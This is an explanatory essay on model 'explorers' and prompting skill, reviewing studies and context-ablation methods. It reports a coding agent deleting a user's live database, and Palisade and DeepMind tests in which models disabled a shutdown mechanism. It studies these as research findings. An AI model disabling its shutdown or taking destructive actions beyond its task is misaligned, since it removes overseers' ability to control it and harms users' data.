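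Another commenter found the experiments interesting because the model reportedly settled into different patterns depending on the first few tokens of the text. But this person wouldn't have trusted the results without checking them, and Raemon hadn't looked closely into whether the agent had really run the experiments. They disagreed about whether the text looked interesting. Rerunning the experiments would have been a better test of Janus's ability to recognize a finding.

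A third person thought that Janus, if mistaken, had probably just grown to love the models. People who devote themselves to a subject often play down its faults, as some economists do with capitalism, but still understand it far better than most people. On this view, an explorer can be both unusually perceptive and biased, so demonstrating the bias doesn't disprove the skill.

The commenter who liked the experiments also wrote that Janus's circle had earned the name "LLM whisperers" and could do remarkable things with prompts. A critic asked where to find the programmers or artists who got better work from models than anyone else. The critic wanted to see a result that would impress someone without much context, or one that the critic had tried and failed to achieve. So far, the critic had only seen models "go a bit crazy and say weird stuff".

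One person answered that explorers were clearly good at jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what its developer has forbidden. The skeptic replied that the best-known jailbreaker, Pliny, didn't seem to belong to Janus's circle. A good jailbreak must also leave the model able to do the forbidden task well, so developing one requires measuring performance, which the skeptic had never seen this group do. The person who had raised jailbreaks had no examples saved, and Claude couldn't find any when asked, so they conceded that their case was weaker.

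Another commenter thought the reputation was a holdover from the early models. A base model might continue a plain request as a mediocre programmer would, so a context that suggested a brilliant programmer could greatly improve the code. Developers have since trained models to write like the brilliant programmer by default, so a clever prompt now adds much less on average.

This is a good argument about ordinary tasks, but it applies less well to a conversation about a model's retirement, where the explorer isn't trying to get the expert answer that post-training favors. Skill may not be necessary there either. When Lu and colleagues had GPT-5 play the user, it moved other models away from their default characters just by discussing such subjects. Explorers may see unusual behavior mostly because few other people talk to models about these things for so long.

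The critic's demand for software or art is fair if explorers claim to get better work out of models, but less suitable if they claim to notice what others miss. A birdwatcher who can identify a warbler from two notes has a real skill that produces neither, and it can be tested by counting correct identifications. The critic also complained of a lack of great ideas, especially in recent years. The older record is better, since Marks and colleagues credit Janus among the predecessors of their persona view, and explorers were posting about Claude's "spiritual bliss" before Anthropic measured it.

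### Handling a model well

A defender answered the critic differently, saying that Janus's circle is good at diagnosing why models fail particular users. In this account, some people get poor results because of their personality and communication style. They curse at the model as they would at broken code, and it performs worse. In a May 2026 post included in Vendrov's thread, Janus wrote that being an asshole isn't the only reason Opus 4.7 doesn't work for people, but is "a sufficient reason".

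One abusive user who got good work from the model would refute a literal reading of this claim. Janus may have meant only that hostility makes failure more likely, which is plausible because hostile messages are part of the context. Giving a model the same tasks in friendly and hostile wording would test the weaker claim.

Janus went much further in explaining why Opus 4.6, working as a coding agent, had deleted a user's live database. Janus thought the model had done it intentionally, or that "their subconscious" had, because it was angry and hurt. When the user asked for an explanation, the model began its reply with a rule against guessing, in capitals and with a swear word, and then wrote that it had broken that rule. It wrote that it had assumed the deletion would affect only a test copy, without checking or reading the documentation.

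This explanation describes a careless mistake, though a model's explanation of its own past action isn't strong evidence of the cause. The rule does suggest that the user wrote to the model angrily. But careless mistakes are common in software work, even among people on good terms with their colleagues, so the deletion is very weak evidence of resentment. A reader of Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, who treats models like valued colleagues, also thought Claude had probably just made a mistake.

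*LLM Shibboleths determine AI effectiveness* (2025) attributes much of the difference between programmers who are satisfied with language models and those who aren't to their expertise. Training data contains both confused questions from novices and precise ones from experts, and how someone asks affects the kind of answer they get. If rude users also ask vaguer questions, an explorer could easily mistake the effect of vagueness for the effect of rudeness.

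Some good prompting practices are easy to write down, and people can follow them without an intuition for how the model behaves. For example, Zvi Mowshowitz's *Opus 4.7 Part 2* passes on Anthropic's advice to specify the task in the first message and reduce how often the model needs input from the user.

### Knowledge that is hard to put into words

Explorers might answer that the most important part of their skill can't be written down. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called such knowledge tacit, and observed in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that we can know more than we can tell. For example, most people can pick out a friend's face in a crowd but can't explain how.

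His earlier book *Personal Knowledge* (1958) has an example that fits explorers well. A medical student watches a radiologist discuss shadows on a chest X-ray. At first the student can't see what the radiologist describes and suspects the experts are making it up. After a few weeks of looking and listening, the student begins to see it too.

The sociologist Harry Collins found that physicists rely on tacit knowledge. For *The TEA Set* (1974), he studied British laboratories trying to copy a new kind of gas laser. No scientist succeeded using only written sources, and talking to someone who knew about the laser but hadn't built one wasn't enough either. Even those who learned from a successful builder often needed long contact and sometimes still failed. Builders did not always know which details mattered. One important detail was the length of certain wires.

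So it isn't absurd for explorers to claim a skill that they can't fully explain, but they still need to show results, because difficulty in describing a skill isn't evidence that it exists. Others could check the skills of the radiologist and the laser builders. Surgery or the later course of an illness can show whether the radiologist was right, and a laser either works or doesn't. People can also learn this kind of skill by practicing with someone who has it. If explorers have such a skill, their apprentices should get better at something that outsiders can score, such as recognizing which model wrote an unlabeled passage.

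Apprenticeship is weaker evidence when the only result is a strange conversation. A student who spends a month with an explorer may learn to notice what a model does, but may also pick up the explorer's expectations and ways of steering. If both get the same confession from Claude, the student may have learned to lead Claude to it in the same way. The student's success would show that the technique can be taught, but not that the confession reveals how Claude behaves with other people.

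### When failure is always the tester's fault

Defending *Language Ex Machina*, Janus wrote that such writing requires "a very receptive attitude", because a reader who doesn't give it the benefit of the doubt will miss its potential meaning. This is true of a lot of difficult writing. But a reader determined to find meaning can also find it in nonsense, so the attitude Janus recommends makes both real and imaginary discoveries more likely.

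The claim "You would see it if you talked to the model properly" can become empty, as Lemoine's defense of LaMDA nearly did. Suppose an explorer predicts that a behavior will appear in 60 percent of properly conducted conversations. Ten people try and none sees it. If the prediction is right and all ten conversations were proper, the chance of this was 0.4¹⁰, or about 1 in 10,000, so the result is strong evidence against the prediction. But if the explorer decides afterward that the testers were all too cold, too suspicious or too eager, none of the ten conversations counts against it.

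The testers may have been at fault. A reader of Mowshowitz's blog asked how a user could know what counts as reasonable treatment, and how anyone would find out if it came to include a hug every three queries. The remedy, again, is to state the requirement in advance. Janus's advice about jokes does this, at least roughly, because someone who doesn't know whether the model was funny can still tell whether the tester started a silly conversation.

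In *Changing Order* (1985), Collins described a similar problem that he called the experimenter's regress. In 1969 the physicist Joseph Weber announced that he had detected gravitational waves. Other groups built detectors and found nothing, and Weber argued that their equipment differed from his. Physicists couldn't tell who had built a good detector without knowing whether there were waves of the strength Weber reported, but they needed a good detector to find that out. The laser builders didn't have this problem because everyone agreed on what a working laser did.

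The regress is worst when the claim is broad. Vendrov began the LessWrong discussion because Davidad, a researcher who had worked on ambitious plans for AI safety, had become much less worried about AI after what seemed to be thousands of hours of talking with models. Davidad now thought that recent models had grasped what it means to be good, rather than merely mirroring human values. As Vendrov understood it, Davidad and Janus believed that benchmarks capture this goodness poorly and people have to experience it through conversation. (Vendrov later agreed that he had summarized Davidad's position unfairly.) Either they were right, he wrote, or the models had fooled them. He didn't expect conclusive evidence either way, and suggested keeping a reserve of safety researchers who don't talk to models. But those researchers would lack the experience that is supposed to be convincing, and anyone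 who gained it might be fooled in the same way.

Physicists partly escaped their regress by feeding artificial pulses of known strength into the detectors. If a detector registered the pulses, its owner's failure to find gravitational waves was harder to dismiss. Explorers and their critics could do something similar with a model that researchers have secretly trained to have a particular habit. If a tester finds that habit but repeatedly fails to find the behavior an explorer has reported in another model, the explorer can less convincingly blame the tester's lack of skill. The explorer could still argue that the planted habit was easier to find, but would then have to explain why.

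## What studies find about skill in prompting

Research on ordinary users partly supports explorers' belief in their own skill. Some people get better answers from the same model than others do, and their ability to solve the problems alone doesn't fully explain the difference. Evidence that this advantage carries over to new tasks and models and grows with practice would strengthen the explorers' case, but there is much less of it.

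### Ability alone and ability with AI

Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analyzed data from 667 people who answered test questions with and without a chatbot. The chatbot was either OpenAI's GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model from Meta. GPT-4o improved people's performance by 29 percentage points and Llama by 23. According to Northeastern University's *Want to get better at using AI?*, when each worked alone, people got about 56 percent of the questions right, GPT-4o 71 percent and Llama 39 percent. So people gained a lot even from Llama, which did worse than they did.

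Raw scores are a poor measure of skill when people answer different questions, because some get harder ones. Riedl and Weidmann therefore used item response theory, a method common in standardized testing, which estimates people's abilities and the difficulty of the questions together. Their model gives each person two abilities, θ for working alone and κ for working with AI. If *b* is the difficulty of a question, a simplified version looks like this:

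P(correct alone) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

P(correct with AI) = 1 / (1 + e^−(κ − b))

Working alone, two people with a θ of 0 each have a 50 percent chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0. With the chatbot, the one with a κ of 1 has a 73 percent chance and the one with a κ of 2 has an 88 percent chance. If AI gave everyone the same bonus, κ would be unnecessary, because people's results without the chatbot would predict who did best with it.

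Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, report that a statistical model with two abilities predicted people's answers better than a model with one, by a margin about five times its standard error. People who did well alone also did best with AI, although weaker solvers gained more from it.

There is good evidence that κ measures more than willingness to copy the chatbot's answers. People also improved on questions that the chatbot could not answer alone, where copying wouldn't help. Those who gained most on these questions tended to gain most on the ones it could answer, with a correlation of 0.80. But this evidence depends on how researchers decide what a model can't answer. GPT-4o does much better on school mathematics when it can write out its reasoning than when it must reply with a single letter, so a question that a model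 gets wrong in the single-letter format may be easy for it in a conversation.

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) compares people using the same two models with people and models working alone. In mathematics, people with GPT-4o did better than people alone but worse than GPT-4o did when given the full question. Users often described the problem less clearly than the original text did, but they also caught some of the chatbot's mistakes, and Llama made more mistakes than GPT-4o. The two models were 25 points apart alone, 9 points apart when people went straight to the chatbot, and 5 points apart when people tried the question themselves first. Describing a problem and judging an answer are different abilities, and someone could be good at only one.

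### Taking the model's perspective

In Riedl and Weidmann's study, people who were better at inferring other people's perspectives did better when working with AI, but not when working alone. Northeastern University's account illustrates the difference with participants' prompts. Some wrote "Help me answer this question" and left out the question. Others told the chatbot that they were bad at math and asked it to explain as if they were 12. Riedl concluded that "There's no special AI skill", only ordinary soft skills.

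The study can't establish that this is true of explorers who think they have learned something unusual. Anyone with hundreds of hours of experience will remember to include the question. The trait that distinguishes careful users from careless ones may therefore not explain differences among careful users, just as knowing the rules of chess doesn't predict who will win a tournament.

Riedl and Weidmann found that a user's perspective-taking also varied from moment to moment, and that the chatbot's answers got better or worse with it. A measure that changes this quickly presumably comes from the messages themselves, so part of the finding may be that clearer messages get better answers. Riedl and Rosas report that people who scored zero on perspective-taking gained nothing from the chatbot, but the 95 percent interval for that estimate runs from −0.84 to 0.70, so a sizable gain or loss is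 also possible.

A short preliminary paper, *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence* (2026), reports a similar pattern. Perspective-taking, intellectual humility and curiosity distinguished the people who reached the most productive way of working with AI that the paper identified, but raw cognitive ability did not. A preregistered replication is in preparation.

None of this identifies skilled individuals very well. In the ChatBench experiment, each participant answered only nine questions with the chatbot. Someone who would get 75 percent right in the long run has about a 17 percent chance of getting five or fewer out of nine, and someone who would get 60 percent right has a 23 percent chance of getting seven or more. Hundreds of participants are enough to show that people differ, but ranking them would produce many mistakes. They also did everything in one sitting,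 so someone who was alert that day could appear to have a lasting skill.

### Whether the skill transfers

The correlation of 0.80 suggests that people who use a chatbot well on one set of test questions also do so on others. There is no comparable evidence across models, because Riedl and Weidmann compared GPT-4o and Llama using two separate groups of people. Chang and colleagues also assigned each participant one model at random, and only one subject, so their data can't show whether someone who uses a chatbot well for physics also does so for moral reasoning.

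To test whether prompting skill transfers between models, researchers could have the same people use several models and correlate their scores across models, after adjusting for what each person can do alone. A correlation close to 1 would indicate a general skill, while one close to 0 would mean either that people get good at handling one model or that the test was too short to measure anything. Explorers claim both general skill and knowledge of particular models. Knowing the habits of Claude 3 Opus is valuable even if it doesn't help with Gemini, but an explorer who relies on experience with old models to interpret a new one needs the skill to be general.

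Research suggests that much of what people learn about prompting is specific to the kind of task. In *Which Prompting Technique Should I Use?*, Santana Junior, Benjamin and colleagues (2025) tested 14 techniques on 10 programming tasks with four models. The techniques included assigning the model a role, appealing to its emotions and having it ask itself questions. The researchers wrote ten versions of each prompt so that one unlucky phrase wouldn't decide the result. The techniques that worked best on tasks requiring complex logic differed from those that worked best on tasks that depended more on context and examples.

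*Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* criticizes prompt libraries for treating prompts as reusable, since a prompt that works well with one model may do worse or fail completely with its successor. Knowing a list of techniques from the GPT-3 era is therefore weak evidence of skill with Opus 4.7. There may still be a general skill in noticing that an old prompt has stopped working and quickly finding a new one.

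### Practice and self-selection

In usage data, people with older accounts get better results, as one would expect if practice helped. Anthropic (2026) compared Claude users who had signed up at least six months earlier with newer users, using conversations from one week in February 2026. The longer-standing users' conversations were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed. Some of the gap came from the tasks they chose, and it fell to about 3 points among people doing the same narrowly defined task, such as valuing a particular company. After further adjustments for the model, the type of use and the country, the gap was about 4 points.

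Anthropic suggests that people may be learning by doing, but acknowledges two other explanations. One is that early users of a new technology are unusual, many of them programmers, and may have been better at using Claude from the start. Comparing people who bring Claude the same task doesn't remove this problem, because an accountant and a student can both ask for help with a valuation. The other is that people who got poor results stopped using Claude and dropped out of the data.

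The second explanation could account for the whole difference. Suppose half of all new users succeed in 80 percent of their conversations and the other half in 60 percent, for an average of 70 percent. Within six months, half of the less successful group give up, and everyone else stays. The remaining users now succeed in 73 percent of their conversations, 3 points more than newcomers, although nobody has learned anything.

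Time since sign-up is also a crude measure of experience. Someone who signed up a year ago and has hardly used Claude since counts as experienced, while someone who has used it for 300 hours in three months does not. Claude also judged whether each conversation succeeded, and experienced users may write in a way that makes a conversation look successful to Claude whether or not they got what they needed. Following the same people from the day they signed up would help with the problem of dropouts, but the models they use would be improving meanwhile.

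An experiment could separate practice from self-selection by assigning people to training at random. Most existing work on training is less rigorous. *Use Me Wisely* (Ognibene, Donabauer and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier pilot in which high school students tried to get certain outputs from ChatGPT without instruction and failed. After researchers demonstrated some techniques, the students wrote more structured prompts and got better outputs. The lesson may have worked, but the students had also learned from their failed attempts. A better comparison would give other students the same practice time without a lesson, then test everyone on a new task.

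Laboratory studies of people working with AI have given them little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reexamined 74 such studies of tasks such as classifying images and predicting house prices. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two did alone. But the typical study consisted of one session of about 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback on whether answers were right. Only ten studies included conditions with such feedback.

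People working with AI tended to do slightly better than the better of the two alone when they received feedback, and slightly worse when they didn't. The estimated difference between these conditions was 0.34 standard deviations, with an interval that just includes zero. The difference was larger (0.60) and the evidence stronger when the AI explained its answers, perhaps because people need feedback to learn which explanations to trust. No study assigned feedback at random, so the studies that provided it may have differed in other ways. Still, the finding fits what is known about learning, and suggests that hours of use matter less than whether people discover their mistakes.

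### Whether wording matters less than it did

Ognibene and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, which found that novices brought expectations from human conversation to prompting and struggled to predict or control what the model would write. Two years later, Riedl and Weidmann found that a talent for understanding other people helped. Post-training may have made models respond more as people expect, so that habits that once got in the way are now useful. But the studies measured different things, so the contrast could also have other causes.

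Several well-known prompting tricks have lost much of their value. Telling a model to "think step by step" used to be standard advice. *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, a 2025 report in Wharton Generative AI Labs' *Research and Insights*, tested this instruction on eight models using 198 difficult science questions, with 25 trials per question in each condition. The instruction could make reasoning models less accurate, and it adds little because these models already work through a problem before they answer.

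The same group found that telling a model to act as an expert generally doesn't improve its answers, although OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all recommended assigning roles. Penn Today reports that this held for most of the models tested. Lennart Meincke, one of the researchers, says in Knowledge at Wharton's *Why you shouldn't ask chatbots to act like an expert* that people assumed personas would help when language models first came out, "but it matters less today". This supports the LessWrong commenter's view that explorers' reputation as prompters was a holdover from the early models.

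Wharton's researchers also offered to tip models and threatened them, and found no significant effect on benchmark scores. This is mild evidence against Janus's view that hostility is enough to ruin a model's work, though one threat before a science question is very different from hours of abuse during a coding project. Ognibene and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which rude prompts sometimes led to worse results. Newer models may be less sensitive to rudeness, or the Wharton threats may not have resembled ordinary rudeness.

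Telling the model what you want still helps a lot. *Less Back-and-Forth* (Ghosh, 2026) compared short prompts with versions rewritten from a checklist that covered the model's role or rules, the purpose of the task and the format of the answer. Across ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, the short prompts averaged 5.67 out of 8 and the checklist prompts 7.50. The largest gain was in coding, from 4.67 to 7.83, but the short coding prompt was "Generate code for user input", which doesn't specify a language or what the code should do, and no model could reliably guess those details. The study was small, and one person ran and scored all the trials for each model, so the exact figures deserve little weight. It mostly shows that leaving out details makes answers worse, and that a checklist anyone can follow in a minute fixes much of the problem.

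These studies compare techniques but don't measure how fast the value of wording has declined. Measuring this would require running the same prompt variations on a series of models. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) uses this design to test how irrelevant details in a prompt affect the choices of OpenAI models going back to GPT-4. It also runs identical prompts repeatedly to measure how much the choices vary by chance.

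If wording matters less on tests with correct answers, it doesn't follow that it matters less elsewhere. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that models agreed much more readily when the user seemed to want validation. Models' answers about physics are also probably firmer than their answers about their own loneliness, so wording could still matter a lot for loneliness after it has stopped mattering for physics.

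### Good results without good interpretations

Nearly all of this research uses tasks on which people can recognize success. Riedl and Weidmann had an answer key, and Ghosh's raters could check whether the code did what the prompt asked. An explorer who asks whether Opus 4.7 resents its makers has no comparable way to check the answer. The studies therefore support the view that some people are better at getting good work from a model, and they make it plausible that some are also better at getting it to behave in a particular way. But someone can be good at eliciting a behavior and still misjudge what it shows about the model.

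There is reason to expect skill at producing a passage and skill at interpreting it to develop separately, because explorers get better feedback on the first. An explorer trying to produce a certain kind of passage finds out within seconds whether the attempt worked, and after hundreds of hours should be very good at it. But an explorer who concludes that the passage expresses a lasting disposition may never find out whether that was right. In Berger and colleagues' trial-by-trial data from three studies, people learned to rely on a better-performing AI only when they had informative signals about it. If the same is true of explorers, long experience could make them more confident in their interpretations without making the interpretations more accurate.

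The ability that Riedl and Weidmann measured could even make interpretation harder. People who are good at it give the model the background it needs to understand them. This helps with a physics problem, because the answer doesn't depend on who is asking. In a conversation about the model's inner life, the same background makes it easier for the model to mirror the person, so people who are better at being understood need to check more carefully whether the model is only doing that.

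## Testing a behavior by removing or replacing parts of its conversation

A prompter who suspects that a model is only mirroring them can use context ablation, which means removing or replacing part of the saved conversation, running it again and measuring whether the behavior persists. If it persists without the prompter's hints, the model did not need them at that point. Counterfactual prompting is more selective. The prompter changes only one feature of the context, such as whether a question presumes a secret, and compares the outputs.

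### How to run the test

1. Define the behavior and write a scoring rule before generating any new replies. "Writes that it fears its retirement" is a usable definition, but "seems sad" is not.
2. Save the conversation up to and including the user's last message before the behavior appeared.
3. Make altered copies. Each should change one part of the conversation and end with the same last message.
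4. Sample many replies to the original and to each copy, under the same settings.
5. Have someone score the replies without knowing which version they came from, then compare the rates.

Each kind of copy tests a different explanation.

| Altered copy | What it tests |
|---|---|
| No history, only the last message | Whether the behavior needs the conversation at all |
| Meaningless filler of equal length | Whether any long input has the same effect |
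| The same turns in shuffled order | Whether the gradual build-up matters, or only the contents |
| An unrelated real conversation | Whether this conversation matters, or any real one would do |
| The user's turns in neutral wording | Whether the user's hints, praise and emotion matter |
| The model's earlier replies removed | Whether the model is continuing what it already wrote |

Removing the whole history is the crudest of these changes, because the last message may no longer make sense. Huang and colleagues classified users' messages in real conversations and found that only 36.4 percent were largely self-contained. They also tried the milder change of replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary. Doing this to an explorer's transcript would keep the fact that the model had mentioned a fear but remove the mournful prose, and could show whether the prose was sustaining the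 behavior.

Since every copy ends with the same message, the comparison can't measure what that message contributes. A last message like "What are you afraid of?" invites the model to name a fear, whatever came before it. The tester should end with a neutral question or vary the last message separately.

### An invented example

Suppose an explorer spends an afternoon discussing retirement with a model. The explorer then asks a bland question about the coming months, and the model writes that it dreads them. The explorer samples 100 replies to each of three versions of the conversation.

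| Version | Replies expressing dread |
|---|---|
| Full history | 62 |
| Filler of equal length | 4 |
| User's turns reworded neutrally, model's replies kept | 11 |

The result with filler shows that a long input isn't enough to produce the dread. Rewording the user's turns lowers the rate by 51 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval of about 11 points either way:

1.96 × √(0.62 × 0.38 / 100 + 0.11 × 0.89 / 100) ≈ 0.11

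The true drop is therefore probably between 40 and 62 points, so the user's wording mattered a great deal in this conversation. The neutral version's rate is 7 points above the filler's, with an interval of about 7 points either way, which is too uncertain to show whether the rest of the conversation still had any effect.

Parts of a context interact, so we can't conclude that the user was responsible for 51 of the 62 replies and the model for the others. Suppose a fourth version keeps the user's original messages but removes the model's earlier replies, and the rate falls to 15, a drop of 47 points. The two drops add up to 98 points, although the original rate was only 62. This can happen when the behavior depends on both the user's sympathy and the model's earlier complaints. If removing both gives a rate of 4, the user's wording accounts for 51 points when the tester removes it first,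 but only 11 when the tester removes the model's replies first.

The neutral version also still contains the replies that the model wrote to the original, sympathetic messages, so it doesn't show what a neutral user would have seen. The tester could have the model write new replies to the neutral messages, one turn at a time, but later messages might then refer to things the model never wrote. The interval covers only chance variation within this conversation, and another conversation about retirement could give quite different numbers.

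An explorer could object that neutral wording hides the behavior, like the stiff questions that Lemoine thought had misled Tiku. To test this, the tester can write another copy of the conversation in which the user is just as warm but plainly expects the model to be content. If the model still expresses dread about 62 percent of the time, it may need warmth but isn't following the user's expectations. If the dread nearly disappears, mirroring is the better explanation.

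### Comparing an edit with a harmless one

Taking the sympathy out of a sentence also changes its length, vocabulary and rhythm, and the model may be reacting to any of these. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek-R1 on 919 medical exam questions. The model changed 14.1 percent of its answers when they paraphrased one sentence and 14.9 percent when they swapped the patient's gender, so the second figure alone would be misleading as evidence of gender bias.

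Yang and colleagues recommend comparing every targeted edit with a harmless rewording that changes about as much of the text, because the amount of text changed can itself affect the answers. On one question about patients' care, a small Llama model changed 6 percent of its answers when a paraphrase altered 5 percent of the tokens, and 14 percent of its answers when a paraphrase altered 60 percent of the tokens.

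Yang and colleagues used this method, which compares an edit's effect with that of a paraphrase, to recheck an earlier study that had found that models' medical advice depended on patients' gender and style of writing. Only 5 of 120 tests showed an effect clearly larger than a paraphrase's. Sampling each prompt repeatedly was not enough to prevent false alarms. In 14 of 24 comparisons, the edit had a larger effect than the random variation between answers to the same prompt, but 12 of those 14 effects were not clearly larger than a paraphrase's. The method can still find real effects. When the researchers changed biographies from male to female, two Qwen models became slightly but consistently less likely to identify the person as a professor rather than a nurse.

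The explorer in the invented example therefore needs a version that rewords the user's turns just as heavily but keeps their sympathy and hints. If this version still gives about 60, the drop to 11 came from losing the sympathy and hints. If it gives 30, much of the drop came from the rewording, and the behavior depended on details of phrasing that nobody thought important. But a paraphrase can change the meaning by accident, so this comparison may also hide a real effect.

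### Replacing the model's own replies

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested how models' earlier replies affected their final answers on tasks such as mathematics and coding, where a user revealed the requirements bit by bit. In finished conversations, they kept the user's messages, replaced every reply except the last with "Acknowledged." and had the same model write a new final answer. Across 2,973 conversations with five models, the average score rose only slightly, from 0.550 to 0.577 on a scale from 0 to 1.

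The small average hides large changes in both directions. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, 303 of 595 failures became successes and 195 of 1,329 successes became failures. A tester who looked only at the average could easily conclude that the earlier replies hardly mattered.

Replacing a long reply with the single word "Acknowledged." also shortens the context, so for 264 conversations the researchers added a version that repeated the word until it matched the length of each original reply. The short replacement raised scores by 0.069 and the long one by 0.068, so the shorter context doesn't explain the improvement. But the long replacement is unusual text for a conversation, and the models may have reacted to that.

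Li and colleagues also took 237 conversations that had gone badly and replaced one reply at a time, letting the model rewrite everything after it. At least one replacement improved the result in 63.7 percent of the conversations, and in two-thirds of those, several replacements did. Someone looking for the single moment when a conversation turned may therefore find several, or find one and miss the others.

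Some of these improvements may be luck. The researchers chose the conversations because they had gone badly, so some would probably have gone better on a second attempt even without an edit. When the researchers repeated the tests behind 60 of the largest effects twice, only 43 effects had the same direction all three times, even though the researchers had set the models to vary as little as possible.

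The user's messages also stayed the same throughout. If the model had really written "Acknowledged." every time, a person would have complained or left. Li and colleagues therefore measured the replies' direct effect on the model, but not the effect they would have had by changing how the user responded.

### Coding sessions that changed how models answered

*ContextEcho* (May 2026, later revised) applies context ablation to conversations that had nothing to do with a model's character. Volunteers donated 57 long sessions with AI agents, most of them spent writing software. The researchers copied a session at a chosen point, asked a question on the copy, such as "What's your favorite programming language and why?", and then discarded the copy so the question couldn't affect later measurements. For comparison, they asked the same question after meaningless filler with the same length and turn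 structure.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the answers from 0 to 3 without seeing which version they came from. A score of 3 meant a fully assistant-like answer, such as one disclaiming personal preferences, and 0 meant an unhedged personal answer. The drift gap at a given point is

Δ = (1/|P|) × Σ [ J(p, filler) − J(p, session) ]

Here *P* is the set of questions, the sum runs over each question *p* in it, and *J* is the average score for that question after filler or after the real session. A positive gap means the session moved the model away from its usual assistant manner.

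The main comparison covered 23 models but only one of the sessions, a Claude Code session with 1,242 user turns. All but one of the models answered at 12 points in the session. The drift gap was at least 0.30 for 17 models. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, averaged 2.38 after filler and 1.67 after the session.

When asked about its favorite language after filler text, Claude Sonnet 4.5 began its answer by disclaiming personal preferences. Later in the real session, it chose Python because "the feedback loop is instant". Six models that drifted changed about as much on questions such as "Are we friends?" and "Do you think you're conscious?" as on questions about coding. They hardly changed on questions about their name or whether they were a person. On purely factual questions, such as 7 times 8, 21 of the 22 models tested showed no drift.

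These models began stating preferences although nobody in the session had been exploring their character, which is good evidence that a model can drop its usual disclaimers without an explorer leading it to. It is much weaker support for explorers' more dramatic reports, because the models were asked directly for a favorite, and choosing Python is a much milder response than dreading retirement. The score also doesn't measure honesty, since a model that disclaims preferences gets a higher score whether or not the disclaimer is true.

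Like the measurement in bits, the gap is hard to interpret without the two scores used to calculate it, because a gap near zero can mean two opposite things. Llama 3.3 70B scored about 2.6 in both versions because it kept its assistant manner. Claude Opus 4.1 scored about 0.9 in both, so it was already answering personally after filler.

The researchers then studied Claude Sonnet 5 across all 57 sessions and added more control versions. Scores for shuffled sessions and unrelated real sessions differed from the original scores by less than 0.02 points. So no one history was responsible for the drift, and real work of almost any kind seems to have a similar effect. The drift was also present at the first checkpoint and declined slightly afterward, so it doesn't need hours of growing familiarity. In the shorter coding conversations, by contrast, models stayed near the assistant end of the Assistant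 Axis.

The size of the measured effect depended heavily on the control. In one comparison, the gap was 0.20 when the control was meaningless filler and 0.68 when it was an empty context. Filler evidently moved the answers too, so a tester who compared the session only with an empty context would have reported an effect more than three times as large.

### Judges, small samples and borrowed transcripts

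The scores in *ContextEcho* depend on which model judges. With the main judge, Claude Sonnet 5's average gap across the 57 sessions was 0.165. Five judges from different model families gave averages between −0.116 and 0.166, so even the direction of the gap varied. The consensus of two of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a GPT model, was 0.025, with a 95 percent interval from −0.010 to 0.060. These results leave it unclear whether Sonnet 5 drifted at all.

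Larger effects were more consistent across judges. In the main comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 each scored answers from 19 of the models and found an average gap of 0.32. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 consistently drifted more than Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, whichever judge scored them. The ranking of models is therefore more trustworthy than the exact size of any gap.

In September 2026, the researchers added three newer models, each tested on ten sessions. Claude Opus 5 had a gap of 1.20, the largest in the study, while Claude Fable 5.1's was 0.16 and GPT-6's was 0.01. These gaps differ so much that a result for one newer model is evidently a poor guide to another, even when both come from the same company.

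Small samples also produced false results. DeepSeek V3 appeared to become much more assistant-like in a run with five answers per version at one point in the session, where the gap was −1.00 under both judges. With 125 answers per version, the gap was 0.44 under one judge and 0.54 under the other. Some answers in the first run had come back empty, which made the error worse. An explorer who compares two versions five times each could easily publish an effect in the wrong direction.

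All 23 models continued a session in which Claude had written the earlier replies, so a GPT or Gemini model received a long history in another model's voice, presented as its own. Its gap may show how readily it adopts Claude's manner rather than how it would change during its own work. On the same model, Claude Code sessions had about twice the effect of sessions from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. This fits that explanation but could also reflect different users or tasks. The researchers acknowledge that they have not tested all 23 models on sessions of their own.

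### Instructions and apparent self-preservation

Counterfactual prompting has been most revealing in tests where models seem to protect themselves. Palisade Research, an organization that studies dangerous AI behavior, gave models a series of simple problems and warned them partway through that continuing would shut them down. Some models disabled the shutdown mechanism, which looks like a wish to survive, but shutdown would also have prevented them from finishing the problems.

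In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team varied the instructions in a similar test. The model had to request math problems one at a time and submit all the answers at the end. After its third request, it was told that the next one would trigger a shutdown. The researchers counted a run as noncompliant if the model did anything other than immediately make that request. The table gives Gemini 2.5 Pro's results from 1,000 runs of each version.

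| Version | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Told in advance to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Told that shutdown takes priority, and to keep requesting problems | 100% |
| Same, and told that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Shutdown only after submitting the answers | 100% |

The last two versions are the most informative. Raising the stakes for the model's survival did not bring the resistance back, and removing the conflict with the task eliminated it even without the clarified instructions. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini complied fully in these versions, in 500 runs each. If the models had been trying to survive, they should have resisted after finishing their work too. The pattern is better explained by the models trying to finish the task, although they could still have a weak preference for survival.

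The clarified instructions gave shutdown priority and also explained how to comply. They included the explanation because Gemini had sometimes stopped acting altogether, apparently as a way of accepting shutdown. The rise from 84 to 100 percent therefore can't be credited to the priority alone.

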